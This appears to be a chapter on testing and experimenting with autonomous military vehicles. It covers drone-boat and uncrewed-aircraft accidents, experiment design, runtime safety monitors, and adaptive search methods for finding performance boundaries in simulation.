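The first took place on 23 June 2025 in a harbour in California, where the US Navy was preparing to test autonomy software from two companies on small drone boats. Katrina Manson describes it in detail in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Support vessels were towing the drones out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off, when one drone's autonomy came on. Its software required it to keep 80 metres from all other objects,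 but it was tied to the towboat. It sped off, swung from side to side across the towboat's path and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. The drone then turned back towards the towboat at speed. Another captain put a boat in its way, and a third pulled the first captain out about three minutes after the trouble began.

In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that started the engine. Manson adds that investigators traced the command to an operator on the dock, who had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The programme then fitted a physical button to block such commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

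A human error started the accident, and one mistaken message was enough to defeat the safeguard. The keep-away rule, though sensible for a boat at sea, made the accident worse. Testers who chose conditions based on the intended use would have had no reason to test the boat under tow, because its autonomy was supposed to be off. An experimenter who asked what would happen if the autonomy came on anyway could have found the problem with nobody aboard the towboat. Nobody has publicly explained why the drone turned back.

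In July 2025 two drone boats collided during another Navy test off California. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, reported in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) that one boat had stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a rival manufacturer's boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). An anonymous source told Reuters that both Navy accidents resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The source did not say which causes applied to which accident, and the Navy and both manufacturers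 declined to comment.

The collision is weak evidence for unknowns that nobody could have specified, because a stationary vessel ahead is among the first cases anyone would include in a collision-avoidance requirement. Seven years earlier, Sparrow and colleagues had cited two crashes in which Tesla cars in a semi-autonomous mode hit stationary fire engines at 60 miles per hour. If communication between the systems failed, integration testing would have been the natural place to discover the problem.

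On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter prototype that General Atomics built for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

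The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvres and had flown only about 43 times. The firm's standard autopilot has 9.3 million flight hours. A fault that occurs in one flight in 100 has about a 65% chance of not appearing in 43 flights. However, this was an error in flight control, not a strange decision by an autonomous agent. It fits the 1989 description of an unprecedented system better than it fits any theory of emergence.

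### How new the problem is

Complex systems were surprising their testers before crews were removed. No learned component appears in the published explanations for these accidents, and a mistaken command, a failure between two pieces of software and a wrong figure for weight could all occur in a crewed vehicle. The Department of Defense accepts that problems of coverage "are not unique to autonomous systems". It adds that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even without machine learning. The 1989 definition does not depend on autonomy either.

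If a helmsman had been aboard the towed boat, the obvious response to a sudden surge would have been to close the throttle, but the towboat's captain had no way to take control. Requirements for crewed systems have always had gaps like this, and crews have covered many of them without anyone recording it. Crews are not a perfect safeguard. The US military loses people and equipment every year in accidents with highly trained operators, so it would be unfair to judge an autonomous system against an operator who never errs. But a designer who removes the crew has to find out what the crew was doing to cover these gaps.

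How much remains unknown varies greatly with the degree of autonomy. Sparrow and colleagues see no new testing problem in anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold, or in other functions that combine information from a few sensors. The same is true of a military vehicle that gains only a little autonomy of this sort. As engineers add sensors and let the software control more of the steering, acceleration and braking, the number of combinations to test grows until exhaustive testing is no longer feasible. A vehicle can pass that point through a series of upgrades, none of which looked like a new kind of system.

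## How an experiment is planned and run

The patrol boat's specification covers an encounter with one vessel crossing from starboard. In a busy harbour mouth, the boat might have six vessels around it at once, and no requirement describes what it should do there. Its testers can find out what it does by running an experiment, usually as a series of short cycles.

### One cycle

The team starts with a question, in this case how the boat behaves in crowded water, and turns it into an objective that leaves the answer open. The Department of Defense wants developers and operational users to help define the objectives and interpret the results. A coxswain might tell the team that fishing boats stop without warning to haul their nets, which a software engineer may never have seen.

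The team then chooses scenarios. The Department recommends a mix of normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. In a normal scenario, three vessels might hold steady courses past the boat. In an abnormal one, a vessel might lose power and drift across the boat's path. In a hostile one, a speedboat might repeatedly cut in front of the boat to make it stop. The team can try hundreds of variations in simulation, or have software search for revealing ones, and then test a few on the water.

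Instruments are harder to choose than in the 16-run test, because the team does not yet know which measurement will matter. The closest distance between hulls was enough to test the collision requirement, but in crowded water a boat that stopped and never moved again might score very well on that measure. *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (Alberts and Hayes, eds., 2002), a handbook from the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program, describes an early experiment on future US operations in which the participants reorganised themselves and changed how they worked during the event. The organisers reported this as a major finding, but nobody had set up a way to record the changes, so they could not turn the finding into precise hypotheses for later research.

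The Department of Defense recommends recording an autonomous system's internal software states as well as its sensor data and performance, using tools it calls "cognitive instrumentation". These log what the software perceives, how it represents its surroundings and how it reaches a decision. If an autonomous boat stops for no visible reason, the log may show that the camera system detected a vessel that wasn't there, or that the route planner rejected every way forward. Engineers can then distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. But the logs can contain more data than analysts can easily handle, and they may still not explain decisions made by learned components.

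After the runs, the team compares the results with what it expected, and then changes either the system or the question. For example, the boat might stop whenever three vessels come within 200 metres. If the cause is a badly chosen setting, engineers correct it and the team repeats the runs. If an experienced coxswain says stopping was sensible, the team may ask instead how long the boat should wait before it moves again. The Department describes this as a continuous loop of testing, analysis and refinement, and it allows the evaluation criteria to change during the experiment.

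### Discovery, hypothesis testing and demonstration

CCRP sorts military experiments into three types by purpose. In a discovery experiment, people try out something new and observe how it works and how others use it. The German military did this before the Second World War with short-range radios, using Volkswagens in place of tanks. The experimenters learned how reliable the radios were and how units could best use them, without paying for a tank force. Discovery experiments can rule out ideas that don't work and suggest hypotheses about those that might. They usually have too few trials for statistical conclusions and too little control to establish what caused a result.

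In a hypothesis-testing experiment, the experimenters vary the factor they think is the cause, hold other relevant factors constant, and check whether the predicted effect appears. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested whether officers understood a situation better from specially tailored displays than from standard military maps. Both displays drew on the same information, all the officers had at least ten years' service, and their time to study the displays was limited. The experimenters tried to disprove the "null hypothesis" that the tailored displays made no improvement, and rejected it after finding significant differences. CCRP notes that this result supports the original hypothesis without proving it. The experiment did not identify which features of the displays had helped.

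The patrol boat's team could move from discovery to hypothesis testing in the same way. After seeing the boat freeze among several vessels, engineers might write a version that slows down earlier and predict that it will spend less time stationary than the current version in the same traffic. The team would need new runs to test this, because the runs that suggested the idea aren't independent evidence for it.

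Demonstration experiments show an audience something that is already known. The organisers use established technology and arrange the setting so that it works. This can win support for a good system. But CCRP reports that the Department of Defense has more than once moved a capability built for a particular demonstration into a very different setting, where it failed because nobody had adapted it. Visiting admirals who watched the patrol boat weave through six vessels would learn that it can handle that arrangement, but not how often it would succeed or what it would do in another.

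By this classification, the experimentation testing that the Department of Defense described in 2025 is mostly discovery, with some hypothesis testing once the questions become more specific. A pure demonstration hardly counts as experimentation testing, because its organisers try to avoid surprises.

British and American terms differ. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021) covers experiments that inform decisions about future forces, including Royal Navy and Royal Marines work with autonomous systems near the shore. It divides experiments into discovery, development and validation. Development experiments mature an idea until it can be validated, and validation experiments test its effectiveness as far as practicable. The British definition of experimentation includes work to "validate a solution or choice", whereas the US Air Force's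 412th Test Wing excludes confirming operational effectiveness from the purposes of an experiment. An American tester might therefore see a British validation experiment on the patrol boat as an early operational test.

### Kass's five elements

Kass, in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), defines a military experiment as exploring the effects of changing a capability or the conditions in which forces use it. Kass had spent 25 years designing and analysing field tests and experiments, mainly for the US Army, and wrote the article for testers who knew less about experiments. It divides any experiment into five elements:

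- The *treatment* is the possible cause, such as the boat's new software that slows down earlier.
- The *experimental unit* is whoever or whatever uses the treatment, here the boat together with its remote operators.
- The *effect* is the result that might follow, such as less time spent stationary.
- A *trial* is one observation of the unit with the treatment or its alternative, including all the surrounding conditions. One passage through the traffic is a trial.
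- The *analysis* compares trials, in this case passages with the new software and passages with the old.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses the same five. It asks the sponsor, who owns the problem, to agree on the treatment and help define the operational setting, because even a well-run experiment is wasted if it addresses the wrong problem.

### Kass's four conditions of validity

Kass calls an experiment valid if it provides enough evidence to conclude whether the treatment caused the effect. Kass explains the conditions for validity with a two-day exercise. A unit uses its current sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, and the experimenters measure the percentage of targets the unit detects.

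The unit must be able to use the new capability. Kass calls it "almost a truism" that the main lesson of most experiments is that the capability was not ready. The equipment may not work as advertised, or the operators may have had too little training. If the new sensors do not function, a low detection rate does not show what working sensors would achieve.

Experimenters must also be able to detect a change. If the detection rate varies widely from run to run because of weather, visibility or operator skill, the variation may hide a real improvement. Experimenters can reduce the variation by calibrating instruments, limiting the variety of targets and controlling the time of day, or they can collect more observations.

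If detections rise on the second day, the experimenters have to isolate the cause, because the operators may have done better after practising on the first day. *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity* (Kass, 2009), a set of slides for a Pentagon working group on test design, shows how the order of trials can create or remove error due to practice. In its example, a unit uses a current system on two days and a future system on two others. The systems are equally good, and each contributes one point on each day it is used. Practice adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 points on successive days, so the daily scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 whichever system the unit uses.

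| Order over four days | Total for current system | Total for future system |
|---|---|---|
| Current, current, future, future | 3 | 7 |
| Current, future, current, future | 4 | 6 |
| Current, future, future, current | 5 | 5 |

Only the last order shows that the systems are equal, because practice helps by the same amount each day. If the unit learned most of what it needed on the first day and scored 1, 3, 4 and 4, the same order would give the current system 5 points and the future system 7, even though they are equal. Counterbalancing therefore reduces the error but may not remove it, and Kass also advises training the unit to its best performance before the trials start.

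Finally, the experimenters must be able to relate the result to actual operations, which depends on realistic scenarios, typical users, an opponent who reacts, and equipment that represents the future system well. A hand-picked crew on a familiar range may get results that an ordinary crew cannot repeat at sea.

These conditions fit hypothesis testing better than discovery. A team that only wants to see what the boat does among six vessels has not predicted an effect, so it has less need to isolate a cause. The team still needs a working boat and realistic traffic, and if someone then claims that the traffic made the boat stop, the other conditions apply too.

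The continuous refinement that the Department of Defense recommends can make an experiment less valid. One of the 21 threats to validity that Kass lists is a system whose functions change between trials, and the remedy is to keep the configuration fixed. If engineers patch the patrol boat's software after every run, they can't tell whether the boat improved because of the patches, because the sea became calmer, or because the drivers of the other vessels learned how it reacts. As a compromise, the team can freeze the software for a block of runs, patch it between blocks, and then repeat some earlier scenarios. The team tests fewer software versions this way but can learn more about each one.

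### Why one experiment is not enough

Kass argues that no experiment can fully satisfy all four conditions, because meeting one works against the others. Repeating nearly identical trials makes it easier to detect a change and isolate its cause, but real operations are less uniform. Letting both sides act freely makes the event more realistic, but then many things differ between trials at once. Even running more trials has a drawback, since the participants get to know the scenario.

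The available methods have different weaknesses. In a computer simulation that runs without human intervention, experimenters can replay the same battle many times and change one parameter, which is ideal for isolating a cause. But the simulation rests on assumptions, so critics can doubt that its results apply to real operations. Having real staff officers work with simulated sensors and forces makes the decisions more realistic but the results more variable, and people often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent. War games in which officers plan moves and a neutral group judges the outcome can show large differences between strategies, but two games differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Field experiments come closest to real operations, but they need a working prototype, and organisers can seldom run many trials.

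Kass recommends a campaign, a set of experiments whose strengths compensate for one another's weaknesses. Priorities change as a campaign proceeds. Early on, experimenters can tolerate false positives, because a later experiment can reject a bad idea but nobody will return to a good one that was dropped. To justify a concept, they need to measure the improvement and identify its cause. When they assess a prototype for a commander, showing that ordinary users can operate it in realistic conditions matters more than understanding every causal link.

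A campaign can put a field exercise between two rounds of simulation. The first round compares many configurations and scenarios to help the team choose what to try in the field. After the exercise, analysts adjust the simulation until it matches the results, then use it to rerun the alternatives there was no time to try in the field. Kass recommends choosing the field scenario that gives the new capability its best chance, because a capability that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. This is reasonable for deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, but poor advice for finding out where an autonomous boat stops behaving well, because success in favourable conditions reveals little about difficult ones. Similarly, matching the simulation to one exercise does not show that it is accurate for different traffic.

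A big exercise containing many experiments can't replace a campaign. CCRP judged that Millennium Challenge 2002, a major US exercise then in preparation, was too large and complex for analysts to determine cause and effect for its many innovations. The US command responsible had therefore scheduled smaller experiments on particular elements, such as the value of publicly available information.

Kass guessed that about half of test engineers would call testing and experimenting similar, and that far fewer experimenters would, and announced a follow-up article comparing the two. In the 2009 slides, which make part of that comparison, Kass asks whether an operational test has the same five elements, with the system under test as the treatment. Kass also remarks that having equipment that doesn't work as promised and users who lack training "sounds familiar" to operational testers, and suggests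 that a test of a single system may have less need of several methods than a large experiment with many innovations. Kass poses these points as questions, but they support the view that tests and experiments share most of their technique and differ mainly in what people want from the result.

### Wording the objectives

At the 412th Test Wing, planners normally start from system requirements, derive objectives and then measures, and later trace the conclusions back to the requirements. Carlson and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for an experiment, and tell planners to keep its objectives and measures general enough to leave room for exploration.

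The wing's list of official verbs affects what planners can promise in an objective. Besides "evaluate" and "characterize", they can use "collect", which means gathering data for another organisation to analyse, and "demonstrate", which means showing that a function works, usually with a yes-or-no result. Carlson and colleagues expect experimenters mostly to collect data and characterise unknowns. The Department of Defense later suggested looser wording, with objectives that begin "Explore the …" or "Perform the … experiment". "Explore" is not one of the wing's verbs, although Carlson and colleagues allow other phrasing if the team agrees on what it means.

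The choice of verb matters for the patrol boat. "Evaluate the boat's performance in crowded water" requires a rating, but nobody has agreed on what good performance is. "Demonstrate that the boat can pass safely among six vessels" assumes that it can, which encourages the team to choose easy traffic. "Explore the boat's behaviour among one to six vessels" avoids both problems, but almost any day on the water would satisfy it, so the team also needs a question that it could fail to answer. The Department similarly asks for flexibility together with enough rigour to answer the experiment's core questions.

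The UK Ministry of Defence wants even a discovery experiment to have a broad hypothesis, which leaves freedom to explore but keeps the work achievable. It also lists questions for sponsors and designers to settle together, including why the issue matters, what baseline the team will compare with, what it will measure, and how large a difference would interest the sponsor. The last answer is valuable for hypothesis testing because it determines how many trials the team needs, but in a discovery experiment the sponsor may not yet know what could differ.

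The British handbook is for people who commission experiments. It refers them to other manuals for detailed design, including GUIDEx, from an allied research body. The American guidebook refers readers to a separate *DoD Experimentation Guidebook* for tools.

### A plan for the patrol boat

A short plan for the experiment in crowded water could look like this.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
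| Objective | Explore the patrol boat's behaviour in crowded water |
| Question | How do the boat's choices change as traffic grows from one vessel to six, and when does it stop making progress? |
| Factors the team varies | One, three or six other vessels; all of them keep to the collision rules, or one ignores them; open water or a channel 300 metres wide |
| Conditions the team only records | Wind, waves, current and glare |
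| Data | Position and speed of every vessel; closest distances; time the boat spends stationary; vessels it detects; routes it considers and rejects; every takeover by an operator or safety monitor; comments from an experienced coxswain |
| May change between runs | The next scenario, the vessels' starting positions, additional measures, the method of analysis |
| May change only between blocks of runs | The boat's autonomy software, sensors and settings |
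| May not change without new safety approval | The test area, speed limits, minimum distances and the safety monitor's settings |
| May not change at all | The team keeps the data from every run, including abandoned ones |

The three factors give 12 combinations, few enough for the team to simulate each one many times before choosing some to test on the water. The list includes time spent stationary to detect cases like the three boats that all give way to one another indefinitely, since the distances between them would look excellent throughout.

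Under this plan the team can move the remaining runs to sunset on the spot if the safety approval covers sunset, a change that would have spoiled the 16-run demonstration. It helps to write down in advance which changes the team may make, because the 412th Test Wing holds its readiness review after officials have approved the test and safety plans, ideally several weeks before testing. Carlson and colleagues also suggest keeping the data analysis plan in a separate document, so that the team can update its methods without formally amending the approved package.

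The wing's planners also distinguish an unexpected result from an "unexpected test event". The team investigates any result that differs from what the test plan predicts, but only the safety plan determines whether an unexpected test event has occurred. Without this distinction, each discovery could halt an experimental team's work. The planners treat instruments in a similar way. An aircraft that loses a measurement essential for safe flight returns to base, but if the measurement matters only to a single test point, the crew may still be able to fly the others. For the patrol boat, a failed position feed to the safety monitor would end the outing, but if the log of rejected routes failed, the team could continue with runs that did not need it.

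### Keeping an unpredictable system safe

Testers usually begin where a mistake does the least harm and increase the difficulty in steps. They can start with a simulation, then run the autonomy software on a surrogate platform, a well-understood vehicle that stands in for the final one. For aircraft, the Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics to a small, cheap drone, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. If something goes wrong on a familiar vehicle, testers can more confidently look for the cause in the software. They still have to check that the final vehicle turns, stops and senses in much the same way as the surrogate, or the earlier results may mislead them.

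On the water, the patrol boat's team would add a limit on the test area and a safety monitor. The monitor is an example of runtime assurance, in which separate software continuously checks the system and takes over when the system approaches a safety limit. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), another handbook for the 412th Test Wing, says the monitor has to detect a problem reliably and switch control to a simple recovery mode that testers trust. The autonomy can then behave unexpectedly inside what the handbook calls a "sandbox", and testers need not understand it fully beforehand. The Air Force Test Pilot School has used this approach on a crewed Learjet and a crewed F-16, with protection that prevents the aircraft from going out of control while the autonomy flies.

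Testers start slowly because a faster boat needs more room to stop. In an invented example, the patrol boat's monitor takes two seconds to detect a problem and cut the engines, and the boat then needs 80 metres to stop from 20 knots, slowing at a steady rate. The boat travels about 100 metres in the roughly 18 seconds after the problem starts, so the monitor must act at least 100 metres inside the edge of the test area, with more room for currents and position errors. A vessel coming straight at the boat at 20 knots would cover another 180 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to take over while they were still about 280 metres apart. With both at 5 knots, that distance falls to about 25 metres.

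At 20 knots, then, the monitor would end the run before the team saw how the autonomy handled a close encounter. Livermore and Leonard's solution for aircraft is to fly a real aircraft towards a simulated one. The autonomy receives data about the simulated aircraft as if it were there and controls the real aircraft in response, with no risk of a collision between the two. Testers can add traffic or degrade the sensor data at little cost. They have to test the sensors separately, because a simulated vessel does not appear on camera. A human pilot in a ground simulator can also fly in formation with a real autonomous aircraft before anyone tries it with both in the air.

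Runtime assurance also has weaknesses. According to Livermore and Leonard, the boundary between safe and unsafe depends on many variables and is often blurred, and more complicated scenarios require a more capable recovery mode. Stopping the engines is safe in open water, but in a narrow channel it could leave the patrol boat in front of a ferry. The Department of Defense adds that the monitor itself needs verification. The monitor can also distort the findings, because each takeover prevents the team from seeing what the autonomy would have done next. The team should report those runs separately. The monitor must also be active whenever the engines could start. In 2025, a drone boat capsized its towboat on the way to a test, while its autonomy was supposedly off.

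These measures reduce the danger to people and property but do not address technical risk, the chance that unproven technology will fail or that the experiment will yield no useful answer. The Department expects higher technical risk in experiments and tells teams to acknowledge and document it. The guidebook does not say who should accept this risk, because it does not cover organisational responsibilities. At the 412th Test Wing, the customer sets a test's budget and schedule, and if the technical reviewers find that these allow too few runs, they record that in their memorandum. In the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff accepts that experimentation means taking risks and tolerating some failure.

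The sponsor should normally accept technical risk, because the sponsor pays for the experiment and needs the answer. A separate authority should decide whether to accept safety risk, as in the airworthiness process. A sponsor might be willing to lose the patrol boat to learn how it fails, but has no right to accept a risk on behalf of passengers on a passing ferry.

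## How testers search for unexpected behaviour

The plan for crowded water has 12 combinations of conditions, all chosen by the team. If the patrol boat misbehaves only among exactly four vessels, or only in a channel 170 metres wide, the planned runs will not reveal it. Testers who want to find unexpected behaviour therefore let a procedure choose some of the scenarios, but they still decide which factors it may vary and how far.

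### Grids, samples and random variation

The simplest procedure is a fixed grid, in which testers pick a few levels of each factor and run every combination. This works well for two or three factors. Six factors at five levels each require 15,625 runs (5⁶), and those runs still try only five values of each factor. If channel width is the only factor that matters, the team has run each of the same five cases 3,125 times.

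A space-filling sample uses runs more efficiently. For a Latin hypercube, testers divide the range of each factor into as many slices as they have runs and use each slice once. With a hundred runs, they can test a hundred channel widths and a hundred wave heights. A Sobol sequence is similar, but it places each new point in a gap between earlier ones, so testers can add runs if they have time left. Both methods sample conditions where the boat always behaves well as densely as those where it is erratic.

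Testers can also vary the test conditions at random. The Department of Defense recommends "automatic domain randomization", a technique from the training of machine-learning models. Software draws new values for the surroundings, such as lighting, weather and terrain, and for the vehicle, such as sensor noise and actuator limits. With little effort, this produces combinations a person might never think of, such as low sun together with a sluggish rudder. The Department warns that experts have to set realistic ranges and that the randomisation can introduce its own biases. The test may also be too easy if developers trained the vehicle's software on the same ranges.

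An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next run, and some adaptive searches look for the most dangerous scenario. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes one for automated driving that rates each simulation by a measure such as time to collision, then uses the ratings to choose later simulations that are likely to be dangerous. This helps a team find crashes, but understanding an autonomous patrol boat also requires knowing where its behaviour changes without a crash, such as where it stops patrolling and returns home. For that, a team can search for performance boundaries instead.

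### An adaptive search, step by step

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) described a boundary search of this kind for US test ranges. In an invented example with a single factor, the patrol boat has to pass between two anchored fishing vessels, and the team wants to know how the width of the gap affects the number of minutes the boat takes to get through. The simulation stops after 30 minutes.

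The team begins with a few runs spread over the range of gap widths. At gaps of 40, 120, 200, 280 and 440 metres, the runs last 30, 30, 8, 6 and 4 minutes. The boat never gets through the two narrowest gaps.

Software then fits a statistical model to these results. Mullins and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of every untested scenario, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the nearest runs. The software can also calculate the prediction's slope, which is how fast the predicted result changes with the gap.

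Next, the software scores the untested scenarios. Mullins's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives the score in this form:

score = |slope|ᵍ × uncertaintyᵛ

A steep slope suggests a performance boundary is near, and high uncertainty means testers have not examined that area closely. They choose the exponents g and v to balance the two.

In the boat example, g is 1 and v is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, straight lines between neighbouring results replace the Gaussian process, and the uncertainty is one minute for every 20 metres from the nearest run.

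| Untested gap | Slope (minutes per 10 metres) | Uncertainty (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 160 metres | 2.75 | 2 | 11 |
| 240 metres | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 360 metres | 0.125 | 4 | 2 |

The team runs the 160-metre gap, and the boat stays stuck for the full 30 minutes. The best candidate is now 180 metres, with a score of 5.5, and the boat gets through in 9 minutes. The team then runs 170 metres, which scores 2.6, and the boat gets stuck again. The next point along the boundary, 175 metres, scores only 1.3, so the team moves to 360 metres, which scores 2. After eight runs, the team knows that the boat's behaviour changes somewhere between 170 and 180 metres. A grid with 10-metre steps would have taken 41 runs.

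The exponents strongly affect where the search places its runs. With v equal to 1, each halving of the interval would roughly double the slope and halve the uncertainty, so the score at the boundary would stay above 5 and the search would never leave it. With a very large v, the slope would have little effect and the search would spread its runs almost evenly.

The search in this example can also miss unexpected behaviour. It gives the 80-metre gap a score of zero because the boat got stuck at the nearest narrower and wider gaps tested, and zero multiplied by any uncertainty is still zero. If the boat went through an 80-metre gap at full speed, this search would not discover it. A real Gaussian process seldom predicts a perfectly flat result, but a search that uses one still tends to neglect areas where the results seem to change little.

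When the runs are used up, the software groups scenarios with similar outcomes. It then pairs each scenario near a boundary between groups with the closest one on the other side, which here gives the pair 170 and 180 metres. An engineer can compare the two runs to find out why the boat aborts in one of them, and the team can test both scenarios on the water.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

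Mullins and colleagues built their search into the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The Department of Defense still lists RAPT among the tools for this kind of testing. RAPT treats the autonomy as a black box and needs only each scenario's settings and the resulting scores, so testers can use it on proprietary software.

Mullins and colleagues first tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. Where the boundaries were sharp, the search covered nearly all of them with less than half as many runs as a Latin hypercube. The dissertation adds a faster variant, which replaces the Gaussian process with a simple calculation. This variant multiplies the variance among the nearest results by the average distance to them, again with exponents. The table shows how many runs each method needed to cover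 90% of the boundaries in two of the test functions.

| Factors in the function | Sobol sequence | Gaussian process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

Adaptive search won in both cases, but a single extra factor made every method at least 23 times as expensive.

The team then simulated an underwater vehicle that had to reach a point on the far side of a two-kilometre area and return before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles stood in the way, and their positions were the test's six factors. The builders gave the vehicle naive software so that there would be boundaries to find. This made the tool's search easier than it would be with a mature vehicle.

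A harder mission in the dissertation had 18 factors, including tides, obstacles, forbidden areas and a time window in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit. Mullins submitted a million runs chosen by adaptive search and another million from a Sobol sequence. The adaptive search reached rare outcomes more often, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together than those from the Sobol runs. Even a million runs cover the possible combinations of 18 factors sparsely.

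The search found behaviour that a person choosing scenarios by hand would be unlikely to expect. In one pair of scenarios, the vehicle completed its mission when it had less time to transmit and failed when it had more. The shorter window made it stop trying to get around a barrier it could not pass, which saved enough fuel to finish its surveys, but it then cut through a forbidden area to get home. With the longer window, it broke no safety rule.

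These searches assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) dropped that assumption by adding disturbances in the current and drift in the vehicle's navigation. They ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each to measure the noise, then built artificial functions with similar noise. As the boundaries became more blurred, the adaptive search gradually lost its advantage until it sampled much as a Sobol sequence does, which was reasonable because there was no longer a pattern to follow.

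The noise also exposed a problem with pass-or-fail scores. In one pair of runs on either side of a pass-or-fail boundary, the vehicle made the same decisions but happened to touch a forbidden area in one run. When Mullins and colleagues grouped the runs by continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, they found pairs in which the vehicle made different decisions about when to go home. Adding every available measure dilutes the search, so someone who knows the mission has to choose a few, and that choice limits what unexpected behaviour the search can find.

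### Newer search methods

Testers can use fewer test runs if they start the search from a model of a similar system, such as the previous version of the boat's software, but the new version may fail in different scenarios. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start from such a model and correct it as results come in. They also choose a fixed share of scenarios at random, which helps find failures in regions the search might otherwise neglect because they look unlikely to contain any.

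One of the three simulated test cases used by Yang and colleagues is a game where three software predators fail if they do not catch their prey in time. The researchers rated the model by its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it picks out the scenarios that end in failure. In the game, the score began at 0.081. After 150,000 tests, it had reached 0.127 with no random scenarios, 0.156 with 20% and 0.149 with 50%. Some randomness helped, but the model still predicted failures poorly in this game. It did much better in a navigation task, where its score rose from 0.119 to 0.592.

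Few military programmes can run 150,000 tests, even in simulation. When data is scarcer, Yang and colleagues blend three ready-made models and adjust only the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests of the predators, the blend scored 0.146, compared with 0.104 for the first method. But they had trained one of the three models on data from the agent under test, and the method learned to rely on that model. A team testing a new patrol boat would not have such a model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the blend would work for them.

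Testers also have to decide when to start adapting. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), plain random sampling did best in the early stages on a very intricate boundary, where a larger first set of runs would have helped. But testers seldom know beforehand how intricate a boundary is.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search that runs in simulation finds failures of the simulator as well as failures of the system. It may even favour simulator failures, because it concentrates on conditions where results change abruptly, and an error in the simulated waves can cause an abrupt change just as the boat's software can. Other simulator errors hide failures of the system. For example, if the simulator gives the boat the exact position of every vessel, the search cannot show how glare affects the boat's cameras.

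Testers can check a result by running the same scenario in two simulators. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired simple simulators with detailed ones to test two automated driving systems. The simple simulators ran 1.8 to 4 times faster, but they sometimes reported failures that the detailed ones did not reproduce, or missed failures that the detailed ones showed. The researchers trained software to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree. The software sent a scenario to the simple simulator when agreement was likely and to the detailed one otherwise. On average, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing with the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. A failure counted as confirmed if the detailed simulator also showed it; none of the scenarios were driven on a road.

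Measured comparisons with a real vehicle are rarer. Mullins reports one in the dissertation, from a November 2017 trial at the US Navy's underwater range at Keyport. The team searched about 120,000 simulated scenarios and chose five boundary pairs to try with an Iver2, an underwater vehicle about a metre and a half long. Before the trial, they simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario to learn what else might happen. They had time for only 24 runs on the water.

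| What changed across the simulated boundary | What happened on the water |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle enters a forbidden area near a waypoint | The same as in simulation |
| Whether it gives up a waypoint close to a forbidden area | The same decision, but a different route afterwards |
| How many surveys it finishes before leaving to transmit | The difference appeared after the team changed the time window |
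| Whether it resumes surveying after transmitting | The difference appeared after the team cut the battery charge, though the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| Whether it transmits before surveying | The same as in simulation, but bad weather allowed only one attempt |

Two of the five pairs therefore matched the simulation closely without any adjustment. The simulation's tidal data had almost no relation to the real currents, and its vehicle speed was also wrong, although Mullins calls it too fast in one passage and too slow in another. Both errors moved the boundaries in a consistent direction, which Mullins calls "execution bias". Such errors are a particular problem for boundary testing. Two scenarios reveal more about the cause of a change when they are close together, but a small error can then more easily put both on the same side of the real boundary. The team therefore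 moved some of the pairs further apart.

Mullins's own assessment is more favourable, because every behaviour seen on the water had appeared either in the original search or among the small variations. That is useful for safety planning, but it is an easier standard to meet, because thousands of variations can include several different behaviours. The trial also did not test perception, because the vehicle had no sonar for detecting obstacles and the team gave it simulated sonar readings of virtual ones. The agreement therefore covers only navigation and decision-making, and comes from one small vehicle on one range.

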